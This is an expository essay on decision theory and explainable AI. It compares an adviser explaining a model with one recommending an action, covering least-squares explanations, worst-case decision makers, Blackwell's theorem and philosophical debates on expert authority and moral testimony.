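# Explaining a model or recommending an action: which helps a decision maker more, and when advice serves their interests

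## Explaining, recommending and deciding on someone's behalf

People often have to make decisions about situations too complicated for them to understand fully, with help from someone who understands more. A minister decides whether to fund a training scheme after economists have estimated its effects. A patient decides whether to have an operation. A transport authority decides where driverless cars may operate, though none of its officials could follow the neural network that steers the cars. Each case has a decision maker, whose preferences the choice should serve, and an adviser, the person or system that knows more.

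An adviser can help by explaining, recommending or deciding. An explanation is a simplified account of the situation that the decision maker can understand and reason from. A recommendation names an action but leaves the choice to the decision maker. Under delegation, the adviser chooses the action and carries it out, and economists call the decision maker the principal. Advisers often combine these forms, as when a doctor recommends a drug and explains why, but the pure forms are easier to compare.

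*Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) formally compares explaining with recommending. Inputs describe the circumstances, such as a person's age and income or the weather and traffic around a car. Outputs describe what follows from them, such as the effect of a programme on that person or the car's speed and steering. The true model is the full relationship between inputs and outputs. It may bend and jump in any number of places, and the decision maker cannot understand it. She can understand only models from a much simpler set, such as straight lines or polynomials up to a fixed degree. An explanation gives her a model from that set in place of the true one.

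### A programme that helps most people and harms a few

Suppose a government is considering a programme that would affect everyone's welfare. Each person has a number x between 0 and 1, such as a rank in the income distribution, and the population is spread evenly over that range. The programme gives +1 to everyone except people with x between 0.45 and 0.55, who lose 4. The status quo gives everyone 0. Nine tenths of the population gain and one tenth lose, so the average effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5, and the worst effect is −4.

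The example uses this true model because a reader can understand it at a glance, although the decision maker in the example cannot. Real programmes have dozens of personal characteristics instead of the single x, and almost no one could understand a model with that many at a glance.

An adviser who wants to explain the programme might fit a straight line to its effects by ordinary least squares, the standard method for minimising the average squared gap between the line and the true effects. Because the harmed group is exactly in the middle, the line is flat, at a gain of 0.5 for every x. This describes the population poorly, since nobody gains 0.5. If the decision maker can also follow a parabola, the best-fitting one falls from a gain of about 1.74 at either end to a loss of about 0.12 in the middle, and is below zero for roughly a quarter of the population. A decision maker who took that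 curve literally would know where the harm was, but she would think it mild and fairly widespread when it is severe and confined to a narrow group.

An explanation can be useful even if it describes the model poorly. Yang and colleagues treat an explanation as information and ask what a decision maker can do with it. They contrast this approach with earlier work on evaluating economic theories, in which a simplified model should come as close to the truth as possible.

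A recommendation about the programme is much shorter, just "adopt" or "reject", with no x and no effects. With delegation, the adviser may send no message at all. The adviser adopts or rejects the programme, and the decision maker finds out afterwards.

These forms of help also differ in who weighs the gains of the many against the losses of the few. After an explanation, the decision maker still has to do this. An adviser who recommends an action has already done it, and an adviser with delegated power has also acted on the result. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of machine recommendations from "interpretable" models, which are simple enough for people to read. It argues that such models help people understand the machine's decision, but do not help them work out what the people affected value or make trade-offs.

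### Actions, outcomes and payoffs

An action is something the decision maker can do, here adopting or rejecting the programme. An outcome is what results from the action together with circumstances outside her control. For example, if she adopts, a person at x = 0.5 ends up 4 worse off. Payoffs, which philosophers call utilities, are numbers that represent her preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, contemporary theorists usually interpret utility as a measure of preference, whereas Bentham and Mill meant pleasure or happiness. The decision maker's preferences need not be selfish. In the programme example, her payoff at each x is the change in that person's welfare.

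An action that can lead to many payoffs can be judged by its expected payoff or its worst-case payoff. The expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs of all outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability, which here is the share of the population that experiences it. If f is the true model, a the action and u the payoff, it is the average of u(x, f(x), a) over the distribution of x. The worst-case payoff is the lowest value of u(x, f(x), a) for any x.

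| Action | Nine tenths of people | People between 0.45 and 0.55 | Expected payoff | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | +1 | −4 | +0.5 | −4 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision maker who goes by expected payoff adopts the programme. A worst-case decision maker, who judges an action only by its worst possible outcome, rejects it despite agreeing with the first on every fact in the table.

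Both have defenders, and political philosophers have long disagreed about them. *Original position arguments* describes the dispute between John Rawls, whose difference principle puts the worst-off first, and the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people in complete ignorance of their own position should treat every outcome as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which favours the highest average. Strictly, Rawls's principle is about how a society shares things out. Judging a gamble by its worst result is a separate rule, which *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* distinguishes from Rawls's principle and calls maximin. In the programme example, x runs over people, so the worst case is a person who loses 4. For the transport authority, x runs over road conditions, and the worst case is a crash in the worst conditions. The arithmetic is the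 same in both, though someone could reasonably be cautious about crashes and relaxed about unequal gains, or the reverse.

### Errors of fact and differences in preferences

Two decision makers can also need different advice even when they agree about averages and worst cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered. If she leaves it at home, she ends up either wet or dry and free. Suppose that being dry and free is worth 10 to her, being dry and encumbered 5, and being wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. Another walker values the same outcomes at 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it. The two walkers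 have the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order, but the right advice is different for each because the strengths of their preferences differ.

Advice can therefore be bad for different reasons. Suppose a decision maker cares about the average effect of the programme and would adopt it if she understood it. One adviser shares her goal but has measured the loss in the middle group as 10 when it is 4, and so calculates an average of 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 and recommends rejecting the programme. A second adviser has the right numbers but counts a unit of loss three times as heavily as a unit of gain, gets 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and also recommends rejecting it. A third looks only at the worst case, which is −4, and recommends the same. The decision maker cannot tell from the recommendation alone which kind of adviser she has.

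The difference matters because the remedies differ. Better data would help the adviser who mismeasured the loss, but not the other advisers, whose data are already perfect. They either don't know her preferences or don't want to act on them.

A companion entry on rivals to expected utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), helps sort such cases by dividing expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for combining them. A mistake about the probabilities or the true model is an error of fact, while utilities express preferences. The combining rule is harder to classify. Some philosophers think reason requires everyone to maximise expected utility, which would mean the worst-case adviser is reasoning badly. Others think people may give bad outcomes extra weight if that reflects their own attitude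 to risk. In judging whether advice serves a particular person, it seems best to count her rule among her preferences. Advice based on averages then does not serve her if she goes by the worst case, even if some philosophers would call her rule irrational.

Advice is aligned when the adviser recommends the action that best fits the decision maker's own preferences, given what the adviser knows. The adviser who mismeasured the loss therefore gave aligned advice, even though it was wrong. Misaligned advice need not involve malice. It can come from an adviser who never asked what the decision maker wanted, as well as from one who earns a commission on every programme that goes ahead.

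*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which people worked with an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. Participants were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation once they learned from explanations that the system penalised non-White or female borrowers. This gave them no reason to think the recommendation would earn less. It is more likely that they cared about something besides profit and had not known until then that the recommendation went against it.

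### Two things called explanation

The participants in that experiment received explanations of what an AI system was doing, while the decision maker in the programme example receives an explanation of how the programme affects people. Researchers use the word "explanation" for both, and treating them as the same thing could cause much confusion.

One kind of explanation describes the whole relationship that matters to the decision, as the flat line and the parabola do for the programme. The other explains why a system produced a single output, such as flagging a scan or turning down an applicant. Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between global and local explanation. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) says that global explanation aims at a model's overall decision logic and local explanation at specific decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the SIR model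 of epidemics as a global example, since anyone can use its few differential equations to simulate an outbreak and see what happens when the rates change. Its local example is the question "Why did my loan get rejected?" Lenders in the United States have long answered that question, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes how US credit law established explanations that point to the particular features behind an individual decision.

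The kind of explanation people need depends on what they have to decide. According to *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), customers and physicians need local explanations because they deal with one case at a time, while business decision makers and scientists generally favour global ones. The minister deciding whether to adopt a programme belongs with the second group because she makes one choice for the whole population.

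The explanations differ in subject as well as scope. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the adviser explains a model that directly determines the decision maker's payoff. A self-driving system steers the car, so a description of its behaviour tells the passenger what will happen if they switch it on, which is the only choice they make. A diagnostic system instead acts as an adviser, giving an opinion about a disease that is present or absent regardless of that opinion. Even a complete, global explanation of the diagnostic system would describe the adviser, so a doctor would learn about the patient only indirectly.

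In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for not ordering one. If that fixed amount is 0.5, the biopsy is worth doing when disease is more likely than not. The physician has the patient's data, a risk score from an AI system, and an explanation of the score, which might highlight parts of a radiograph or show the most similar earlier patient. The system computes the explanation from the patient's data and the score. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the disease, gains nothing from the explanation. It can help a real physician only by helping her use information she already had.

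An explanation of the programme, by contrast, tells the decision maker something about the effects that she could not have found out herself, and an ideal reasoner in her place would want it too. Applying findings about one kind of explanation to the other therefore requires an argument. The economic theory that compares explaining with recommending is about describing the whole relationship, while most experiments on AI-assisted decisions are about explaining single outputs.

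### What divides the two positions

The case for explaining is that a decision maker who understands her situation, even roughly, can apply her own preferences to it even if the adviser doesn't know them. The case for recommending is that she only has to pick one of a few actions, and an adviser who knows her preferences can name the right one even when no explanation she could follow would lead her to it. Yang and colleagues prove results that favour explaining in one case and recommending in the other, depending on whether she goes by the average or the worst case.

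The choice between these positions depends on four questions. First, can an adviser build the decision maker's preferences into a recommendation when one piece of advice may have to serve many people, and when people often know things about themselves that they have not told the adviser? Second, if the adviser has other aims, how far can they diverge from the decision maker's before she does better to ignore the advice or refuse to delegate the decision? Third, does an explanation let her catch an adviser who is steering her, or can the adviser slant an explanation just as easily as a recommendation? Fourth, what do people do with each kind of help? For example, a minister who sees a flat line at +0.5 may well conclude that everybody gains.

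## The case for explaining the model

A minister who concludes from the flat line that everybody gains 0.5 is wrong about every person in the country, but she will still make the right choice if she cares about the average effect. The formal case for explaining starts from the fact that an explanation can be false about each individual and still give the decision maker all the information her choice depends on.

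### Explanations as simplified models

In the framework of Yang and colleagues, the decision maker knows how the inputs are distributed, for instance how many people are at each income rank, but she does not know the true model f. Since f may be almost any bounded function, a full description of it could take infinitely many numbers. She can grasp only models described by a short, fixed list of numbers, such as an intercept and a slope for a straight line or three coefficients for a parabola. The set of models she can grasp is finite-dimensional. It contains the sum of any two of its models and every constant model, such as "everyone gains 0.5".

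An explainer is a rule that turns any true model into an intelligible one. It must leave an already intelligible model unchanged, so effects that lie on a straight line are explained by that line. It must also be linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, and doubling a model doubles its explanation. Yang and colleagues defend linearity with the example of a coin toss that determines which of two patterns of effects the programme has. Each person's expected effect is then halfway between the two patterns, and the explanation should be halfway between the two explanations. Otherwise a coin toss that has nothing to do with the decision would alter the explanation.

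Ordinary least squares meets both requirements, as do the basic forms of two popular tools for explaining AI systems. LIME fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour near one chosen input, and SHAP divides an output among the features that contributed to it. But a rule can meet both requirements and still explain badly. Suppose an adviser measures the programme's effect at x = 0 and at x = 1 and joins the two points with a straight line. This rule is linear and leaves straight lines unchanged, yet it describes the programme as a gain of 1 for everyone, even though some people lose.

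After hearing an explanation, the decision maker can rule out every model that the explainer would have explained differently, but infinitely many models usually remain. For example, the least-squares line at +0.5 fits the programme, but it also fits one that gives everyone 0.5 and one that takes 1 from the middle half of the population and gives 2 to everyone else. She therefore needs an explanation that lets her choose well whichever remaining model is true. Yang and colleagues call such an explanation robustly useful.

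### Why least squares preserves the average

Their positive results require separable payoffs, which have the form

u(x, y, a) = w₀(a) + x·w₁(a) + y·w₂(a).

The first term depends only on the action a. The second is proportional to the input x and the third to the output y, with coefficients that depend on the action. If adopting the programme costs c per person, the payoff at each x is y − c from adoption and 0 from rejection, so the payoffs are separable. The transport authority's payoffs can also be separable, even though each rule for driverless cars has different effects, because the authority can treat the net benefit under each rule as a separate output and subtract that rule's fixed cost. Payoffs are not separable if a unit of output matters more for some people than for others, or if a large loss is more than proportionally bad.

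With separable payoffs, the expected payoff of an action is

U(f, a) = w₀(a) + E[x]·w₁(a) + E[f(x)]·w₂(a),

where E stands for the average over the population. The decision maker already knows her own w's and the average input E[x]. The only thing she lacks is the average output E[f(x)].

If payoffs are separable and the adviser fits the explanation by least squares over the population the decision maker cares about, then any given action has the same expected payoff for her under every true model that shares that explanation (Theorem 1).

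1. Call the explanation φ, and let e(x) = f(x) − φ(x) be its error at x. Least squares picks the intelligible model with the smallest average squared error, E[e²].
2. Suppose the average error were some number r other than zero. Add r to φ at every x. The result is still intelligible, because constants are intelligible and so are sums of intelligible models.
3. The new error is e − r, and its average square is E[e²] − 2r·E[e] + r². Since E[e] = r, this equals E[e²] − r², which is smaller than before. But φ already had the smallest average squared error, so this is a contradiction.
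4. The average error is therefore zero, and φ has the same average as f. Any two models with the same explanation must have the same average output, and by the formula for U they give the same expected payoff from every action.

By Theorem 2, the decision maker can ignore the other models consistent with φ. An explainer maps every intelligible model to itself, so φ is one of the models consistent with the explanation φ. By Theorem 1, every action therefore has the same expected payoff under φ as under f. If she naively treats φ as the literal truth and picks the best action, she gets the same payoff as if she had understood f.

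### One explanation for people with different costs

The programme's average effect is +0.5, so a government that goes by the average should adopt it if the cost per person is below 0.5. The flat line at +0.5 leads to the same rule. A government with a cost of 0.2 correctly expects a net gain of 0.3 and adopts, and one with a cost of 0.7 correctly expects a net loss of 0.2 and rejects. The adviser can publish this one line for both governments without knowing either cost, whereas a single recommendation to adopt would have misled the second.

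The parabola from the earlier example misdescribes the harm, but it would have served them equally well, because its average is also 0.5.

This result is strong, but it depends less on understanding than it might appear to. If only the average matters, the adviser could leave out the line and report the number 0.5, which is itself an explanation for someone who can grasp only constants. The line's slope helps people whose preferences go slightly beyond the separable form. Least squares makes the errors average to zero even when they are weighted by x, so a government that gave people linearly more weight the lower their income rank would also get the right total from the line.

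The explanation can mislead governments with other preferences. One government might, like one of the advisers described earlier, count a unit of loss three times as heavily as a unit of gain. The programme is worth −0.3 to it before any cost, but appears to be worth +0.5 because the flat line contains no losses. Another government might give triple weight to people between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because they have lost out from earlier reforms. The true weighted total is then 0.8 × 1 + 3 × (0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = −0.1, whereas the line gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.7. Both governments would adopt a programme that they ought to reject. The same explanation therefore works for people with different costs but not for everyone with different values, and Yang and colleagues prove that no explanation of this kind helps a worst-case decision maker at all.

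### Why more information is usually better

A much older theorem supports explaining the model, and it doesn't assume separable payoffs. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments and economists now usually call signals. He proved that signal A is at least as good as signal B for every decision maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, exactly when someone who has seen A could produce B from it by throwing away detail or adding random noise, without learning anything more about the world.

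Anyone who can produce B from A can then do whatever she would have done with B, so having A cannot leave her worse off. The converse is also true, though harder to prove. If B cannot be produced from A, some decision maker would do better with B than with A.

For example, suppose that a programme's average effect is equally likely to be −0.2, 0.2 or 0.5. One adviser reports the number. Another recommends adoption only if the number is above 0.3, which is the right advice for a government whose cost is 0.3. Anyone who knows the number can work out this recommendation, but a government that hears only "reject" cannot tell an effect of 0.2 from one of −0.2. The government with a cost of 0.3 does equally well with either adviser. A government with a cost of 0.1 does better with the number, because it adopts at both 0.2 and 0.5 and expects a net benefit of (0.1 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.17. With only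 the recommendation, it rejects whenever it hears "reject", because the two possible effects average zero, which is below its cost. Its expected net benefit is then 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision maker knows how the signal relates to the world, revises her beliefs correctly, and finds the best action, all without needing any time or effort. Under these assumptions, the complete neural network would be the best help for the transport authority, which could use it to calculate any explanation or recommendation. In practice, the authority could not use it. Experiments have found that people also make mistakes with far simpler explanations.

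Blackwell's theorem supports explaining over recommending only where the decision maker could work out the recommendation from the explanation. Advisers usually offer a simplified explanation rather than the full model, and it may leave out what the decision maker needs. For example, a flat line at +0.5 is enough for governments that go by the average, but it doesn't show whether anyone is badly harmed. A decision maker who goes by the worst case therefore can't work out the recommendation from the line, and the theorem doesn't rank one against the other.

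### Experts as advisers

Some philosophers would prefer an expert who gives reasons even if a bare verdict led to the same action. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, contrasts two ways of relying on experts. If an expert is an authority, her word replaces the listener's own reasons, just as a driver stops at a red light without weighing his reasons for hurrying. If she is an adviser, her word is evidence that the listener weighs with everything else he knows. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, defends the authority view, while Lackey defends the adviser view. Lackey writes about what to believe, but much of what she says also applies to what to do.

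The main argument for authority is based on track records. If an expert is right more often than you are, you will make fewer mistakes by deferring to her than by following your own opinion, so it seems you should always defer to her. Zagzebski cites experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green, and it flashes green 75 per cent of the time. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about three quarters of the trials, so they are right only about 62.5 per cent of the time if they spread their guesses at random.

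Lackey answers that always deferring to an expert is a worse policy than deferring except when you know she is wrong, which requires evidence of your own. Zagzebski gives the example of a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Zagzebski allows that you can then stop regarding him as an authority, but Lackey asks how you could notice that the advice was absurd if you had set aside everything else you knew about pills. People who defer also have no reason to gather their own evidence, so they are badly placed if they later lose faith in the authority.

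If experts are advisers, explaining is part of their job. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who gave her the diagnosis but no details. Matilda knows the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she should not assert it flatly, because she could not answer any questions about it. On the authority view, her inability to explain would not matter, and explaining could even make her a worse expert, because it would encourage the patient to give weight to his own uninformed opinions again.

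One objection is that novices cannot weigh what experts tell them. Someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue cannot assess a forensic scientist's reasoning about it. Lackey replies that a novice can have evidence about the scientist even if she has none about the residue, and may reasonably give the scientist's word so much weight that she will almost certainly agree. On this account the novice is still weighing evidence, but it considerably weakens the practical case for explaining. If she accepts the verdict because of the expert's record, she needs to hear about that record and doesn't need the chemistry explained.

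Grundmann replies most directly in *Preemptive Authority*, arguing that an expert has normally considered all of a layperson's evidence and weighed it better. If the layperson then adds her own evidence to the expert's verdict, she counts it twice, and if she departs from the verdict as a result, she is most likely mistaken. He compares her to someone who sees red widgets and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. However vivid the red looks, it is no longer evidence of the widgets' colour. He accepts that his view makes it harder to reject expert claims that sound outrageous, but points out that some of them, such as relativity theory, are true. He defends the view at greater length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) argues for a hybrid, in which the epistemic and moral concerns in each case determine whether to treat the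 expert as an authority or an adviser.

Grundmann's argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support different answers. These conditions plausibly hold when the question is whether a tumour is malignant. They are much less plausible when the question is whether to operate, because the patient knows how much he dreads surgery and what he hopes to do with the next year, and the surgeon may not. Grundmann says that a patient in terrible pain can reject a physician's assurance that he feels none, since the patient has access to his own pain that the physician lacks. Something similar seems true of many preferences. The expert's word can then settle the facts but not the decision, and an explanation lets the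 patient combine those facts with what he alone knows.

### Understanding the reasons

Alison Hills gives a different argument for making up one's own mind, which applies to moral questions. She developed it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restates it in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a survey of the debate. In the survey's example, you can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe her answer. But if you ask her whether it is wrong to eat them and simply believe that answer too, something seems to have gone wrong, even if she is reliable and you have gained knowledge.

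Her explanation is that you have acquired a true verdict but no moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. People who understand why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do both in similar cases. People learn these abilities by practice, as they learn to swim, so nobody can pass them on just by stating a conclusion.

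Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge correctly in new situations. A minister who has heard only "reject" has no basis for judging a later programme with slightly different effects. Hills also thinks understanding affects the moral worth of what people do. In Kant's example, two shopkeepers give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first deserves moral credit. She adds a person who gives correct change only because someone else told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so she concludes that his action also lacks moral worth.

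This standard is harder to meet than Theorem 2's. A minister who adopts the programme because she saw the flat line and concluded that everybody gains has made the right choice by her own values, but for a false reason. She could not justify her decision to someone in the harmed group, because she does not know the group exists. She can weigh the gains of the many against the losses of the few only if someone tells her about those losses. Hills's argument therefore supports explanations that include the morally important facts. These explanations may be quite different from the ones that produce the best average result.

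*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing especially wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question. In one example, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend they trust. The advice is useful because it ends their deliberation. If they went on to deliberate for themselves after hearing the answer, they might well talk themselves out of it. Other people need advice because they are worse than their friends at seeing when a remark is sexist or a joke has become bullying. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which juniors learn partly by accepting the judgements of more experienced colleagues, so taking someone's word can be a step towards understanding.

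Sliwa also argues that the troubling examples usually disturb us for some reason other than the testimony. In her most extreme case, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit. His failing is that he needs to ask, but given that he does, he had better call and do as his friend says. Hills concedes that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do and then do it. She maintains only that this falls short of the ideal.

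The two positions are closer than they look, at least on public decisions. Sliwa's strongest cases involve people with some reason to distrust their own judgement, and a minister who has staked her career on the programme may be one of them. But Sliwa does not defend handing over all one's decisions. She describes Maria, who trusts herself so little that she lets her husband make all her moral decisions. Sliwa finds the case very troubling because Maria seems to have given up her agency. So even on Sliwa's view, the decision maker should use advice to decide for herself what to do.

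### When the explanation describes a slightly different population

All these arguments assume that the explanation describes the people the decision will affect. Theorems 1 and 2 require the adviser to run the regression over exactly the same distribution of inputs that the decision maker uses to judge her payoff. An adviser who works from a survey almost never does this.

Suppose a survey of the programme reaches nobody with x between 0.45 and 0.55. Everyone in the data gains 1, so the regression gives a flat line at +1. A government with an adoption cost of 0.7 expects to gain 0.3 per person and adopts. The programme's true average is still 0.5, so the government loses 0.2 per person. A government with a cost of 0.2 sees the same misleading line but is not harmed, because it would have adopted anyway.

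This example shows the mechanism behind Theorem 3, but the theorem is considerably stronger. The survey here missed a tenth of the population, and the damage was limited because nobody lost more than 4. Under Theorem 3, however close to the true population the sample is required to be, there is some sample distribution at least that close for which the least-squares explanation doesn't improve the outcome the decision maker can guarantee herself.

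In the simplest version, the decision maker can grasp only a single number, so the explanation is just the sample average. The population is spread evenly over a continuous range, so no single point has any weight in it. The sample matches the population except that 1 per cent of its weight falls on people at exactly x = 0.3. Suppose a programme gives everyone k, except that a person at exactly 0.3 gets −99k. The sample average is 0.99k − 0.01 × 99k = 0, but the true average is k. Since k can be any number, positive or negative, a report of "zero on average" is compatible with every possible average effect. The result is the same if the mismatch is only a hundredth of 1 per cent and a person at that point gets −9,999k.

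No real programme looks like that, but explaining why requires the kind of assumption that the theorem leaves out. Yang and colleagues conclude that least-squares estimates from samples can guide decisions only when combined with assumptions about the form of the true relationship or about how the sampling goes wrong. The difficulty may be smaller for AI systems, since an adviser can run a driving system in as many simulated road conditions as the computing budget allows, although those conditions still have to occur in the same proportions as they will on real roads.

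Fairly modest assumptions can be enough to make a decision. If the government knows that its survey missed a tenth of the population, that the people surveyed gain 1 on average, and that nobody can lose more than 4, then the true average is at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. It can safely adopt the policy if the cost is 0.2, but if the cost is 0.7 it would have to find out what happens to the people it missed.

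## The case for recommending an action

A least-squares line gives the correct average effect of a programme but no bound on how bad the effect could be for any one person, so a government that bases its decision on the worst effect learns nothing useful from it.

### Two programmes with the same line

The flat line at +0.5 fits both the programme that leaves the middle tenth worse off by 4 and one that gives everyone 0.5. A worst-case government should reject the first and adopt the second, but it cannot tell from the line which one it is considering.

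Under another programme with the same line, one person in 10,000, in the middle of the range, might lose 1,000 while everyone else gains about 0.6. The loss could be any size, as long as it falls on few enough people or the others gain enough to make up for it. A government that wants to be sure of avoiding such losses has to reject every programme with this line, as it would have done without an explanation. If the programme was the harmless one, everyone misses out on a gain of 0.5.

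Yang and colleagues prove that every linear explainer has this problem. Let R(a) be the lowest payoff that action a could bring, whichever model is true and whatever the input. Let R(φ, a) be the lowest payoff that remains possible once the decision maker has heard the explanation φ and ruled out the models that don't fit it. By their Theorem 4, if almost any bounded function could be the true model, then

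R(φ, a) = R(a)

for every action, every explanation and every linear explainer. Hearing the explanation does not raise the payoff that any action guarantees, so a worst-case decision maker has no reason to change her choice. Unlike the results that favour least squares, this one does not need separable payoffs. The payoff from each action only has to depend on a single dimension of the output.

### Why more detailed explanations don't help

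Theorem 4 holds for any finite number of coefficients, so it also applies when the decision maker can follow a curve more complicated than a straight line.

Suppose she can grasp models with k coefficients (k is 2 for a straight line). Pick any k + 1 people, and for each of them imagine a programme that affects only that person. The explainer turns these programmes into k + 1 intelligible models, each with only k coefficients, so some nonzero combination of the programmes must have an explanation of zero. Because the explainer is linear, we can add any multiple of that combination to the true model without changing its explanation, and this can change the effect on at least one of the k + 1 people by any amount.

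An explanation can therefore determine the effect on at most k people. The rule that joins the effects at x = 0 and x = 1 with a straight line reaches this limit, since it gives the exact effect on those two people and leaves the effect on everyone else undetermined. A polynomial with a thousand coefficients could determine the effect on at most a thousand people, out of a continuous range.

The result holds even if losses are limited. If a compensation scheme capped everyone's loss at 4, adopting would guarantee a payoff of −4 both before and after the explanation.

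Theorem 4 depends on a decision maker who is cautious in two ways. She judges a programme by its worst effect on anyone, and she assumes the worst about which programme she is facing. A minister could be cautious only in the first way. Suppose she has learned from experience that nine in ten programmes with this line have an effect of 0.5 on everyone, and the tenth has an effect of −4 on somebody. The expected worst effect is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.05, and she might reasonably adopt the programme. Theorem 4 does not apply to her, because she has beliefs about which models are likely.

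### Uncertainty about who will take part

A government that decides by averages can face the same difficulty if it does not know exactly whose average matters. Yang and colleagues assume that such a government follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule, under which someone with several possible probability distributions judges an action by its lowest expected payoff across them.

Suppose the adviser reports only an average effect of 0.5, for a population with equal numbers of people from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the income range. The government knows only that each group will make up between 32 and 35 per cent of the people who enrol. The reported average could come from average effects of −100, +101.5 and 0 for the three groups. If their shares turn out to be 34, 32 and 34 per cent, the average effect is −34 + 32.48 = −1.52. With larger gains and losses, the same small change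 in shares could make the average as low as we like.

Theorem 5 generalises this example. If the set of possible populations varies along more dimensions than the intelligible models have coefficients, no linear explainer raises the payoff the decision maker can guarantee herself. In the example, the three shares add up to 100 per cent, so they vary along two dimensions, while a single number has only one coefficient. The result resembles Theorem 3, which covers samples that differ slightly from the population, but Theorem 5 holds even when the adviser's data are perfect.

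The theorem no longer applies if the adviser reports a separate average for each third, because the explanation then has three coefficients and the condition on dimensions fails. The government can work out the overall average for any mix of the groups and find the lowest one. This works only if the government knows roughly how the population might vary. If it has no idea, no finite list of averages will be long enough.

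### Naming the best action

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose relies on the fact that the possible models are infinitely varied but the possible actions are few. The adviser, who understands the true model, can work out the best action and name it. They define a recommender as the rule

G(f) = the action a that maximises the lowest value of u(x, f(x), a) over all x.

The adviser finds the worst payoff from each action and recommends the action whose worst payoff is highest. For a government that is unsure of the population, the adviser finds each action's average payoff in each possible population and recommends the action whose lowest average is highest.

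| Programme | Worst payoff from adopting | Worst payoff from rejecting | Recommendation | Choice after seeing only the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for most, −4 for the middle tenth | −4 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| +0.5 for everyone | +0.5 | 0 | Adopt | Reject |

A government that judges actions by their worst-case payoff does as well by following the recommendation as it would if it understood the true model. It doesn't have to imagine all the models that fit an explanation or calculate the worst payoff under each, which would be demanding even for a straight-line model.

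The formula for G contains u, the decision maker's payoff, so Yang and colleagues say that recommending works only if the adviser can build that payoff into the recommender. An adviser who used expected payoffs would tell the government that judges programmes by their worst case to adopt the harmful programme. Yang and colleagues also warn that a single recommendation may fail if it has to serve people with different preferences, or a person with private information, because following it may not be best for everyone it serves.

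### Reporting the worst effect instead

Theorem 4 covers only linear explainers, so it does not show that recommendations are better than every kind of explanation. Suppose the adviser to a worst-case government reports the worst effect on anyone. This is −4 for the harmful programme and +0.5 for the harmless one, so the government can tell them apart. It would adopt the harmless programme at an adoption cost of 0.2 per person and reject it at 0.7. The adviser can report the worst effect without knowing the cost.

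The worst effect is enough information for any worst-case decision maker whose payoff from adopting is the effect minus a fixed cost, just as the average effect is enough for those who go by the average. This follows from Yang and colleagues' definitions, though they do not make the argument.

The report is not linear because the worst effect of two programmes together can differ from the sum of their separate worst effects. For example, a programme that gives 5 to the middle tenth and nothing to anyone else has a worst effect of 0. If the government runs it alongside the harmful programme, everyone gains 1, so the worst combined effect is +1. A linear report would give −4 + 0 = −4.

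The coin-toss argument for linearity is less convincing for a government that cares about the person with the lowest expected effect. If a coin toss decides between these two programmes, everyone's expected effect is 0.5. The average of the two worst effects is −2, and a government that relied on that figure would reject a gamble that is favourable to everyone.

So explanations can help worst-case decision makers if the adviser knows enough about their preferences to choose the right summary. An adviser who is unsure whether a government goes by the average or the worst case can report both, but other preferences require other numbers. For example, a government that wants to raise the lowest final income needs to know how the effects combine with what people already have. To recommend an action, the adviser must know the decision maker's whole payoff, including her costs, while choosing a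 good summary requires knowing only the payoff's general form.

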